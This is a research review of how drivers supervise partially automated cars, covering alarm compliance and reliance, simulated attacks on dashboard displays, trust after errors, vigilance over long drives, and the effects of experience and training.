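Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance from reliance. In Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, compliance is the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent. A supervising driver complies by taking over when the car requests it, and relies by leaving the car in control when there is no request.

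An invented example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a car meets 1,000 difficult situations and cannot handle 100 of them. Its designers can set the warning to go off readily, or only when a failure seems almost certain.

| | Ready to warn | Reluctant to warn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 98 | 62 |
| Missed failures | 2 | 38 |
| False warnings | 38 | 2 |
| Correct silences | 862 | 898 |
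| Chance that a warning is right | 72% | 97% |
| Chance of a failure during silence | 0.2% | 4.1% |

Both settings make 40 mistakes, so both are 96% accurate. With the first, more than a quarter of warnings are false, so a sensible driver might check the road before acting on one. But silence is almost always safe, so the driver has little reason to watch between warnings. With the second, the driver should act on every warning at once, but also has to keep watching, because the system misses a failure in about one silence in 25. False warnings therefore reduce compliance with warnings, while missed warnings reduce reliance on silence.

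People do not follow this pattern exactly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. They found that misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance. An operator who has seen a false alarm may conclude that the whole system is poor and stop trusting it when it is silent too. Other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance somewhat.

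Much of this research involves operators of simulated drones. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, for example, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues compared a perfect alarm with two 60% reliable alarms, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses, and tracked where the pilots looked. A car's warnings would have to be much more reliable than that to be acceptable, so drivers would have far fewer errors to learn from.

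Real failures are also much rarer than in the example, which makes most warnings false, just as it makes most of a driver's own suspicions false. If the system failed in one situation in 10,000, about one warning in 430 would be correct with the first setting. With the second setting, which misses more failures, about one in 37 would be correct. Designers who want drivers to take warnings seriously therefore have a reason to accept more missed failures, unless they can improve the sensors.

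### Whether reliable warnings make silence more dangerous

If a warning nearly always comes when it should, drivers may stop watching for themselves and be less prepared when it doesn't come. The Toronto experiment supports the idea that drivers may watch less. Drivers who received takeover requests and capability information watched the road less and never acted early, even though they had done a practice drive with sudden braking and knew that the system's braking was limited. But He and colleagues never withheld a request, so they did not measure what happens when a failure comes without warning.

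Rodriguez Paras and Ferris included unwarned failures among warned ones, and drivers reacted slowly to the unwarned ones. This doesn't show that the warnings caused the delay, because every driver received warnings for the other failures. Drivers who never received a warning might have been just as slow, since they would have been playing the same puzzle game.

Some evidence points the other way. In Seppelt and Lee's rain drives, the display froze when the radar failed, yet drivers who had the display did not respond measurably worse than those without it. This evidence is weak because there were few responses and the drivers had experienced so many failures that they had little chance to become complacent. The alarm research also suggests that people rely less on a warning after it has missed something. This protects drivers somewhat when misses are common enough to learn from, but does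 little when they might go years without experiencing one.

Results with the Toronto traffic picture suggest that the loss of attention isn't inevitable. Drivers who saw the picture also received perfectly reliable takeover requests and trusted the system more than drivers with the basic display, yet they anticipated more events. What drivers do while waiting for a request seems to depend partly on what else they can follow on the display.

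Even if warnings do make unwarned failures more dangerous, they can still prevent crashes overall. Suppose that 10% of failures end in a crash when a car has no warning system. With one, 2% of warned failures and 30% of unwarned failures end in a crash. If the system misses one failure in ten, the overall crash rate is 4.8%, less than half of what it was, although the unwarned failures now cause most of the crashes. The warning system does more harm than good only if it misses more than this share of failures:

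benefit when warned / (benefit when warned + harm when unwarned) = 8 / (8 + 20), or about 29%

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An average would also hide the worst cases, because misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed suggest that a warning system could miss few failures over a year but still miss most of those that happen when the sun is low, when the driver also has the most trouble seeing the road.

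## Failed instruments and tampered screens

In most of the experiments described so far, the display worked as intended. A few researchers have deliberately made the display go wrong, usually to study how drivers respond to a cyberattack. Because tampering can look like an accidental fault, these studies are also useful evidence of how drivers respond to accidental faults.

### A truck with every warning lamp lit

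In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, Lanigan (2025) tested 50 people on public roads around Fort Collins, Colorado. They drove a truck without automation and believed the study was about individual driving styles. About halfway through the drive, on a quiet road with a 40 mph limit and room to pull over, the speedometer and engine-speed needles fell to zero. All the warning lamps lit up and a beep sounded twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine kept working normally. The fault lasted a minute, or less if the driver stopped.

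One group of drivers knew nothing about a possible fault. A second group knew that a cyberattack on the truck was possible. The third group knew this too, and had also been told to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over if one happened. Each group included standard drivers, with an ordinary licence, and professionals such as truck drivers and firefighters.

| What the drivers knew | Standard drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance covered (standard / professional) | Average reaction time |
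|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 11 (9%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 828 m / 520 m | 30.3 s |
| An attack was possible | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 674 m / 312 m | 16.1 s |
| An attack was possible, and what to do | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 224 m / 254 m | 7.5 s |

Ten of the eleven uninformed standard drivers kept driving for the full minute with the speedometer showing zero, although Lanigan had expected nearly everyone to stop. They probably slowed down, since they averaged 828 metres in that minute, or about 31 mph, while a truck at 40 mph covers 1,073 metres. However, some may already have been driving below the limit.

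Among standard drivers, instructions made a much bigger difference than a warning. The rise from 1 in 11 to 3 in 10 could easily be chance, but a gap as large as that between 3 in 10 and 10 in 10 would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. The journal version of the study, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that awareness alone is not enough. However, the 10 in 10 result partly reflects obedience. Lanigan had told these drivers to pull over if an attack happened, and one happened on that same drive, whereas an owner would have to remember the advice for years.

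The reaction times need more caution. Lanigan timed how long drivers took to lift their foot completely off the accelerator, and recorded 60 seconds for anyone who never did. The uninformed drivers averaged 30.3 seconds, but this does not mean a typical driver took half a minute to react. The average would be about the same if eight of the 17 had never lifted their foot and the other nine had done so after four seconds. Drivers given instructions reacted reliably faster than uninformed drivers, but not reliably faster than those given only the warning.

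Professionals did not react reliably faster than standard drivers, but they were far more likely to stop. Their training may have affected what they decided to do more than how soon they noticed the fault.

Lanigan filled the uninformed group first, so that its members would be less likely to hear about the attack, and then assigned people at random to the other two groups. Comparisons with the uninformed group were therefore not fully randomized. A researcher also sat in the passenger seat giving directions. The researcher's presence may have made drivers more careful, or led some to assume that the researcher would speak up if something were seriously wrong.

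Lanigan made the fault obvious on purpose to find out what drivers would choose to do once they had noticed it, so the study measures how drivers respond to a fault more than whether they notice it. These drivers also already had their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals. A supervising driver might have to take over first, and because the car would keep driving normally until then, a dead instrument panel could seem less urgent.

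### A flickering dashboard in a Level 2 car

An earlier simulator study at the same university suggests that it does seem less urgent. In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) had 20 people supervise a Level 2 car without telling them to expect an attack. Each person completed four short drives, and something different went wrong in the last minute of each. In one drive, the instrument panel kept going black and coming back on. In the other three, a bright light repeatedly blocked the view ahead, the car did not recognise an altered stop sign, or traffic lights changed every two seconds.

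| What went wrong | Noticed it | Noticed it and stopped | Stopped without noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel going black | 19 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bright light | 19 of 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 of 20 | 7 | 3 |
| Changing traffic lights | 19 of 20 | 13 | 1 |

No driver took over when the panel flickered, although almost all of them noticed. Aliebrahimi suggests that drivers saw no immediate danger, because nothing on the road had changed and no warning had appeared. The risk of driving through a junction with faulty lights is much easier to imagine. Aliebrahimi also cites a simulator study by Zhang and colleagues (2019) in which only half of the ten participants pulled over when a false engine warning came on.

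The drivers may not have been wrong to carry on. Aliebrahimi treated a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, but stopping in a traffic lane because the panel is flickering could cause a rear-end collision. A driver who responded only by watching the road more closely would have counted as not reacting. But a supervising driver with a black panel can't see whether the system is still on. Taking over and driving to a safe place would probably have been better than stopping in the lane or doing nothing.

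The study may also overstate how many people noticed. Aliebrahimi measured noticing with a multiple-choice question after each drive, and recognising an event in a list is easier than spotting it at the time. The question could also miss people who had noticed something else. Three drivers stopped at the altered sign without noticing the alteration, apparently because they compared the car's motion with the road and saw that the car was not going to stop.

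Drivers who were more familiar with cybersecurity tended to score higher on questions about what was happening around them. But Aliebrahimi made 28 such comparisons with only 20 people, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The study did not show that familiarity with cybersecurity made drivers more likely to take over.

### A ransom demand and missing turn signals

In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) of Coventry University compared a conspicuous fault with one that was easy to miss. They tested 38 people, 37 of whom finished, in a moving Level 3 simulator. The participants did a word-search puzzle on paper while the car drove along a motorway. They could take over whenever they liked, but the car never issued a takeover request.

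Each person took three drives, two of which had a fault. In the subtle case, the turn signals failed to appear on the touchscreen and instrument panel while the car overtook. Payre and colleagues mention a Tesla recall over a similar fault. In the obvious case, a message on the touchscreen addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. The car drove correctly throughout.

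Nine people (about 27% of those with usable recordings) took over after the ransom message, and six (about 19%) took over after the signals failed to appear. The difference was not statistically reliable. Only one of the six said afterwards that they had noticed the missing signals.

It is unclear why the other five took over. Nobody took over in the drive without a fault, although it included the same kind of overtaking. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what. Payre and colleagues suggest that the lack of information from the car made drivers less willing to trust it during a risky manoeuvre. A researcher who counted only takeovers would have concluded that all six drivers detected the fault.

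The ransom message, by contrast, could hold the driver's attention for too long. Ban and Jeon, in *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, cite eye-tracking results from Payre's team showing that some drivers looked at the message for more than 12 seconds. At the car's typical speed, it would travel over 300 metres in that time. *The notorious B.I.T*, the team's paper on distraction, treats such visual distraction as a major danger of these attacks. A supervising driver who looked away for that long could miss a real failure.

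One person took over after the ransom message and crashed about four seconds later. The car had been driving properly, so leaving it in control would have been safer, but the driver had no easy way to know that. People who took over also moved the steering wheel more than the automation did. This could be because humans and computers steer differently, so it does not show that the faults made people drive badly.

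### What happened to trust

The Coventry results on trust are mixed. Average ratings of trust in the situation did not differ reliably between the three drives, and general trust in automation did not change reliably from before to after the experiment. Yet *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022) reports that trust fell after both faults, especially after the ransom message.

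People who took over rated their trust in the car lower than those who left it in control. Payre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the faults damaged trust, but people who trusted the car less to begin with may have been more willing to take over. Whether participants went back to the word search is more informative than their ratings. Twenty-four did so after the ransom message, compared with 32 after the missing signals, a reliable difference. Some of those who did not go back after the ransom message may have been suspicious of the car, or they may have been busy reading the message or driving.

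Drivers may remain distrustful after a display fault has ended. Ban and Jeon describe a Level 3 simulator study by Lim and colleagues (2024) in which trust remained low after a later drive without an attack. Some loss of trust after a display fault is reasonable for a supervising driver, at least until the cause is clear.

### What drivers thought had happened

After the drives, the Coventry researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything abnormal. Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022), in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*, analysed the answers about the ransom message. Some recognised a cyberattack, while others described a tablet glitch or spam. One was slow to notice the message because of the word search.

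Many answers were about what the message meant for the car. People were unsure whether the attack had affected only the touchscreen or the driving system as well, and one wondered whether the system might resist an attempt to take over. They generally worried more about the driving than about their personal data. Some said they watched their surroundings more carefully afterwards. Others ignored the message, including one who thought it was the carmaker's problem.

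Several people said that the attack had not felt real or that they knew they were in a simulator. They might have responded more strongly in their own car, with their own money and data at risk.

### Training and warning messages

A short training session seems to make drivers more likely to pull over. In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues tested 32 people aged 18 to 26 in a simulator at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The participants appear to have driven by hand, although Ban and Jeon classify the set-up as Level 2. Everyone faced the same three events in the same order: a siren with no emergency vehicle in sight, a beep with false warning lights on the dashboard, and a car that began changing lanes by itself.

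Parker and colleagues divided the drivers into four groups of eight. One group received about ten minutes of training on cyberattacks and how to respond to them. Another saw and heard a warning message about five seconds after each event began. A third got both, and the fourth got neither.

Training multiplied the odds of pulling over by about 6.6, and training with warnings multiplied them by about 52. If a quarter of the drivers with neither had pulled over, about 69% would have done so with training and 95% with both. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few drivers, and the 95% confidence interval for the combination runs from roughly 6 to 475. Some drivers pulled over for the siren, as they should for a real emergency vehicle, so pulling over did not always mean that they suspected a fault.

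The warning messages attracted drivers' attention but did not reliably change what they did, perhaps partly because two of the three gave no instructions. The messages for the siren and the false lamps warned only of possible distraction and reduced comfort and convenience. The third, shown when the car was changing lanes by itself, instructed drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over. The experiment therefore provides little evidence against warnings that include instructions.

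In *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed the same 32 people's speed and reactions. Drivers generally slowed down when the car started weaving between lanes, but were less likely to after the siren or the false lamps. Similarly, drivers in Aliebrahimi's study responded least to the fault confined to the instruments.

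Trained drivers slowed down more than untrained ones and first reacted about nine seconds sooner. However, the reaction times for the different events are not comparable, because a glance in a mirror or at the dashboard counted as a reaction to the siren and the lamps, while only pulling over counted for the lane changes.

Personality may also affect how drivers respond, but the evidence is thin. Drivers who admitted to more traffic violations slowed down less. Those who scored higher on disinhibition, part of a sensation-seeking test, were more likely to slow down, although researchers usually associate sensation seeking with risky driving. Zhang and colleagues tested many possible influences in a small group of young people, so these results need repeating.

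A newer experiment at Old Dominion University used a placebo programme to control for the effect of simply attending a training session. Petkac (2026), in *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, randomly assigned people to this programme or to one on cyberattacks, then tested them in a simulated automated car. Drivers trained on cyberattacks controlled the car more steadily and looked more often at information relevant to the attacks, though looking more often does not necessarily mean they noticed more.

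Ban and Jeon also summarise a Level 3 simulator study by Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wang group that tested windscreen overlays. The study compared drivers given training, warnings, both or neither, and the results were similar to those in Massachusetts. Trained drivers scanned more and braked in time more often, while some drivers ignored or misunderstood the warnings.

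### When the car announces the attack

In their own experiment, Ban and Jeon alerted drivers to each fault, so the drivers didn't have to discover it themselves. They tested 45 people at Virginia Tech in a simulated Level 4 car, which needs no supervision. A third of the participants had no other task, a third typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. Six times, a beep sounded and a message about a different simulated attack appeared on a central screen. Participants had to press a pedal in response to each message. One attack falsified the speed reading and another froze the screen.

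| Other tasks | Average response time | Average score for situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.79 s | 84% |
| Typing | 4.57 s | 29% |
| Typing and word game | 4.62 s | 30% |

A single task slowed people's responses by about 0.8 seconds, and the second task added almost no further delay. The effect on awareness of the road was much larger, so a driver who responds quickly to an alert may still know little about the traffic around the car.

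These response times are much shorter than those in the truck study, but the Virginia Tech participants knew that alerts would appear and had only to press a pedal. They didn't have to spot the frozen screen, decide whether it mattered or find somewhere to stop. A pedal press could mean different things, from braking to acknowledging the message, and participants responded no faster to alerts about safety than to alerts about personal information. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how fast a supervising driver would respond to a display that went wrong without an alert.

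### Obvious faults and subtle ones

The table below compares the faults in which a display failed without the car explaining the problem.

| Fault | Automation and setting | Noticing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles at zero, all lamps lit, beep | Manual truck, public road | Hard to miss by design | 6 of 17 uninformed drivers stopped |
| Instrument panel going black | Level 2, simulator | 19 of 20 noticed | None took over |
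| Ransom message | Level 3, simulator | Some looked at it for over 12 s | 9 took over |
| Missing turn signals | Level 3, simulator | 1 of the 6 who took over had noticed | 6 took over |

When a fault is obvious, most of the difficulty comes after drivers notice it. If 95% of drivers see the panel flickering and none of them act, making the flicker more conspicuous will not help much. They need to know what the fault might mean and what to do about it. Professional training or three short instructions seem to have given the truck drivers that knowledge.

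If a fault is subtle, drivers may never realize that the display is wrong, and instructions on how to respond to a false display don't help a driver who believes it. Practice in comparing the display with the road could help more, but only if the driver has a reason to compare them at the right moment.

None of these experiments tested a believable false reading without also alerting the driver. A speedometer that falls to zero at 40 mph is plainly wrong, but one that reads 36 may seem normal, as may a lead-vehicle icon that stays on after the system has lost track of the car ahead. Missing turn signals come closest, but they withheld information rather than giving false information about the road. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how hard it is to notice the displays that would mislead a supervising driver most.

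A fault can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road. In a Level 3 simulator study by Louw and colleagues (2019), which Ban and Jeon describe, the system repeatedly failed without a takeover request. At first, drivers stared at the instrument panel, where the failure had occurred. After more failures, they looked more at the road. Few owners will experience enough failures to learn to do this on their own, so it would be sensible to teach them.

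### Why tampering looks like an ordinary fault

Drivers have good reason to assume that a strange display is just a malfunction, because they have far more experience of loose connections, software glitches and spam than of hacked cars. As an invented example, suppose that one dashboard fault in 10,000 results from tampering, and that a particular pattern of lamps is 50 times as likely in an attack as in an ordinary fault. When a driver sees that pattern, the chance of an attack is still only about 0.5%.

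Lanigan suggests that the uninformed truck drivers may have taken the fault for a passing anomaly. It did disappear after a minute, so a driver who waited for it to clear would have felt vindicated. In the Level 2 and Level 3 experiments, the car kept driving normally, which gave people another reason to think only the screen was faulty. An accidental fault is often limited to the screen, but this is less safe to assume after an attack.

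Drivers can't tell from the screen whether a bad cable or tampering caused the problem, but they don't need to know. In either case, it makes sense to watch the road, take control and pull over somewhere safe. The instructions that worked in the truck study did not require drivers to diagnose anything once the fault appeared.

However, Lanigan notes that drivers who know an attack is possible may be more inclined to blame one for an ordinary warning lamp. In signal detection terms, telling drivers to expect attacks shifts their criterion, so it may increase false alarms as well as hits. The truck study had no comparison in which a single harmless lamp came on, so it doesn't show how many of the drivers given instructions would have pulled over unnecessarily. Doing so on the study's quiet road would have delayed them by a minute, but stopping beside a busy motorway could be more dangerous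 than the fault.

Payre and colleagues propose a separate visual and audible warning that would confirm whether the automation was working and tell the driver to avoid using it until further notice. Many of their participants had worried about whether it was working. With the warning, drivers would not have to choose between ignoring every glitch and stopping for all of them. But it would have to run independently of the compromised screen, and it could help only with faults the car had detected.

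## Trust, expectation, time on task and training

Drivers looking at the same road and display may differ in whether they realise that the car needs help. This can depend on what they expect the car to do, how much they trust it, how long they have been watching, how well they know the system, what else they are doing and what training they have had. These factors overlap, since a month of smooth driving builds both trust and experience. Researchers have studied some of them separately, but mostly with road hazards that the car failed to handle rather than displays that were wrong.

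### Expecting the car to act

A driver who sees an obstacle while driving manually knows they have to brake for it themselves, but a supervising driver has to predict whether the car will brake. Usually it does, and a driver who intervened every time would hardly be using the system. A supervising driver can therefore see an obstacle clearly and still do nothing because they expect the car to respond.

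Researchers at Volvo Cars ran a test-track study with 106 of the company's employees, none of whom developed driving automation. Each person supervised a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After the supervised car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The supervised car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. It did not react for the other 76, and 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle.

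| What the 76 drivers had learned | What the car reminded them to do | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| A two-page manual on their role and the car's limits | Watch the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| A half-hour class on the car's limits | Watch the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| A half-hour class on the car's limits | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The class had explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a video had shown drivers what to do about them. The reminders got drivers to watch the road and to hold the wheel when asked. Even with the training and the reminders, some drivers did not act.

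Of the 16 drivers who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to step in. Several drivers had thought the car would cope, and one explained that it "had braked towards the lead car all the time". The obstacle came fully into view about three seconds before impact, when the car was about 58 metres away. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car would have needed about 24 metres to stop, which left the driver about 1.8 seconds to react. Steering round the obstacle would have allowed a little longer, but a driver who waited to see whether the car would brake could easily use up that time.

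Some of these drivers may have looked towards the obstacle without noticing it. It had also been briefly visible on a bend, 14 seconds before the car reached the obstacle. Seven of the 16 were looking towards it then, but said afterwards that they had not noticed it before the lead car swerved, or were not sure. Others noticed the obstacle but misjudged what the car would do.

Looking away may have played a part in some crashes, although the researchers describe all 21 drivers who crashed as having their eyes on the obstacle. Six of the 16 who crashed after the class had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. The setting may also have made drivers more passive, because a safety driver was in the car and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. The 28% crash rate is therefore a poor estimate of how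 often owners would crash, but the experiment shows that having eyes on the road and hands on the wheel does not guarantee a response.

Drivers could make the same mistake with a display. A driver who sees the lead-vehicle icon disappear may still trust the car to slow down.

Drivers are also less likely to notice display errors when they are rare. In a laboratory task with dashboard-camera clips, people missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of the clips contained one as when half did. Briefing them about this beforehand did little to help. Display errors in a working car should be far rarer than the hazards in those clips, so drivers have even less reason to expect one.

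### Trust, and what happens to it after an error

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. Trust that matches the system's average reliability can still be badly wrong in a particular situation. Suppose a car handles 9,999 out of 10,000 cases in which the vehicle in front brakes, but only half of those in which that vehicle swerves away to reveal a stationary object. A driver who has watched the car brake smoothly behind traffic 200 times has good reason to trust it in traffic, but has learned nothing about how it handles stationary objects.

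The Volvo drivers who crashed seem to have carried their trust over in this way. On average, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining their own inaction. But high trust would make a driver check less often and wait longer before acting, and both would make a display error harder to catch.

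One visible error may not be enough to correct a driver's trust. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in a modified Level 2 car, first on public roads and then on a test track. Midway through the track session, either a safety driver in the back seat used a concealed steering wheel to take the car over the lane marking, or the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a much slower one. The car gave no alert in either case. Thirteen drivers had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in.

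| Measure | Change after the surprise |
|---|---|
| Share of time looking away from the road, on average | 3.2 percentage points lower |
| Share of time looking away while watching a video | 8.0 points lower |
| Share of time looking away with no other task | No reliable change |
| Odds of keeping hands off the wheel most of the time | About half |
| Trust in the steering system | No reliable change |

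The drivers became more careful but reported no less trust. Mostly they looked less at the video, since they already watched the road when they had nothing else to do. Measures of calibration based on questionnaires can therefore differ from those based on where drivers look.

There are good reasons why trust might not have fallen. The ratings concerned the steering, but some drivers had met the slow vehicle, where the steering had not failed. In several of those cases the cruise control slowed the car without the driver's help. Some drivers told the researchers that they had wanted to "see what the car would do", and it had done well. All the drivers also continued on the understanding that the researchers had planned no further surprises.

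The Volvo experiments suggest that any gain in caution may not carry over to a different kind of error. The car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the 16 drivers with the manual reached the rubbish bag, and six of them did not steer it back. Five of the 16 later hit the bag, although all had had a chance to see that the car could fail. The five may have learned that the car could drift without learning that it might ignore an obstacle.

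A display that reveals the car's errors could help drivers calibrate their trust, but they may dislike it. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite research in which detailed explanations of the car's actions exposed its errors and made people more anxious but did not make them feel safer. This is another reason not to base display design on drivers' preferences alone.

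### Time on task

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have observed it in work such as monitoring industrial processes and looking for intrusions on computer networks. Supervising a car is similar, because the driver has to pay attention for long periods to catch something that seldom happens.

In the simulator study *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton found that drivers detected fewer and fewer hazards over a 40-minute automated drive and took longer to respond to those they did detect. The drivers also found the task stressful and demanding.

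Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) summarises the team's follow-up experiment, in which 60 people, mostly young, supervised a simulated Level 2 car in fog. Another car was stopped at the side of the road at every junction. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out 38 cm into the driver's lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for a third of a second, and a new one appeared every two or four seconds.

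Even in the first ten minutes, the best-performing group detected only about 88% of the dangerous cars. Detection then fell by 6% to 20% over the drive, depending on the version of the task. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second. People did worse when cars appeared more often, and when they could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on.

False alarms also fell, so part of the decline came from a stricter criterion. Dangerous cars had been about twice as common in practice as in the main drive, and participants probably became more reluctant to press the button as they discovered that these cars were now rarer. But their sensitivity also fell, meaning they became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones. Encouraging drivers to report anything suspicious could correct the stricter criterion but not the loss of sensitivity.

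Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Some attribute it to overload, where watching uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it. Others attribute it to underload, where the task is so dull that the mind wanders. The poorer results in the harder versions favour overload. Overload should also make performance decline faster in those versions, but the decline was not reliably steeper, perhaps because each version had only 15 participants.

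A car should give overloaded drivers less to monitor or suggest a break, but it could give bored drivers something useful to do. *Boring and Demanding* reports that an additional driving-related task may ease the decline under partial automation, which is hard to explain if overload is the only cause. A display could perhaps supply such a task, for example by occasionally asking the driver to confirm which vehicle the car is following. This would also make the driver compare the display with the road, but the question would have to come at a safe moment.

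In *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), Greenlee calls it "untenable" to expect people to supervise these systems reliably. The experiments give cause for concern, but the follow-up asked people to judge 600 or 1,200 nearly identical cars in 40 minutes. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on vigilance at the wheel and found little overlap between the classic laboratory decline in vigilance and the tasks that driving researchers had used. A real motorway offers more variety, and hazards there are far less frequent and usually stay in view for longer than a third of a second.

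Some decline in vigilance would occur in manual driving too, but Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, found a steeper decline when the car drove itself. A driver who has been supervising for half an hour is therefore probably worse at noticing a misleading display than one who has just switched the system on.

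### Experience with the system

Two studies by IIHS, the insurers' research institute, appear to disagree about whether experience helps. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people in Massachusetts drove a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or adjusting the console controls, as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding mistakes in how it had coded the videos.

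The other study suggests that experienced users notice more. In *Bears in our midst* (2021), Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues had 31 people drive a Mercedes on a Maryland interstate for about an hour. Three times, a researcher overtook them in a car that had a large pink teddy bear fixed to the back, wearing a high-visibility jacket. The bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds each time. Afterwards, the drivers said whether they had seen anything odd and, if so, how often.

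Eight of the 31 drivers never reported the bear. Nearly all of the 11 who regularly used a Level 2 system noticed it while using the Mercedes system. New users with the system on were the least likely to notice it, and new users driving manually were in between. While the bear was near, drivers who noticed it and correctly counted its appearances spent 12.7% of the time looking to the sides, compared with 5.7% for those who missed it.

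Mueller and colleagues suggest that new users have to watch what the steering and speed control are doing, which leaves less attention for other traffic, and that supervising the system becomes easier with practice, so drivers can look around more. But the groups were too small for much statistical testing, and the experienced drivers had chosen to own or regularly drive cars with these systems. The researchers also excluded five people who kept switching the system off when they were supposed to use it, and who may have been the most cautious.

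Both findings can be true, because experience may free up drivers' attention while also making them more willing to use a phone. People in the bear study took a single recorded drive and probably behaved well, so the study showed what experienced users could notice when they tried. The month-long study recorded what people did as the car became part of their everyday lives. Mica Endsley, who kept a record of six months with a Tesla, reported both effects. Endsley felt more aware of the road with Autopilot on, but also called the system an "enabler" of bad habits.

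The kind of experience a driver has had probably affects how well they catch a wrong display. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that drivers familiar with adaptive cruise control are better at stepping in when it reaches its limits. An owner whose car hardly ever fails has little chance to learn this skill. Professional safety drivers, who supervise experimental cars, see many more failures. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 26 of these drivers, who had learned to brake or steer in anticipation, take over early and share what they knew about the car's weaknesses.

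Owners' accounts are less encouraging. Mukherjee and colleagues also discuss 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of Full Self-Driving, which Nordhoff and colleagues published in 2023. Some users knowingly bypassed the check for hands on the wheel. Others used the system where it was unsafe because they were inexperienced or did not understand its limits. A clearer display might help drivers who misunderstand the system but would do little for those who deliberately ignore it. Interviews cannot show how common either problem is, or whether these drivers would have noticed an error.

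### Other tasks

In the test-track session described above, Russell and colleagues asked drivers to reply to text messages, watch videos or do nothing else while the Level 2 system was on.

| Task | Share of time looking away from the road, compared with no task |
|---|---|
| Watching a video | 35 percentage points higher |
| Texting | 64 points higher |

Drivers had their hands on the wheel more often when they were texting or watching a video than when they had no other task, possibly to compensate for not looking at the road. A system that checked only for hands on the wheel would therefore have scored their supervision higher while they were texting than while they had no other task.

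The type of task did not reliably affect how quickly the surprise events ended. This is weak evidence that texting is harmless, because each driver had only one surprise and the cruise control could resolve some of the events by itself. A 2016 laboratory study, *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, also found that how long people had looked away did not change how well they detected imminent hazards. The participants sat in a stationary car and watched projected road scenes.

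Time spent looking away could impair drivers' detection of display errors more than their detection of hazards, but these experiments did not test that. An imminent hazard may be obvious as soon as the driver looks up, however long they have been looking away, whereas noticing a wrong display often depends on having seen what came before. For example, a driver who saw the lead car go over the crest of a hill knows that the display should still show an icon for it. A driver who was reading a message at the time sees an empty road and an empty display that matches it.

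### What training changes

Training can make a driver's expectations more or less accurate. Before the drives, Russell and colleagues told half of their participants that the car would handle most curves and rarely need help. They told the other half that it might have difficulty with curves. The researchers could make the steering more or less capable, so only some of these descriptions matched the car.

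On public roads, drivers who had heard the favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, regardless of what the car could do. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.3. On the track, when the car was capable, they looked away for 6.4 percentage points more of the time than drivers of the same car who had heard the cautious description. An accurate description of a system's strengths can therefore make people watch less. Training did not reliably change how quickly the surprise events ended.

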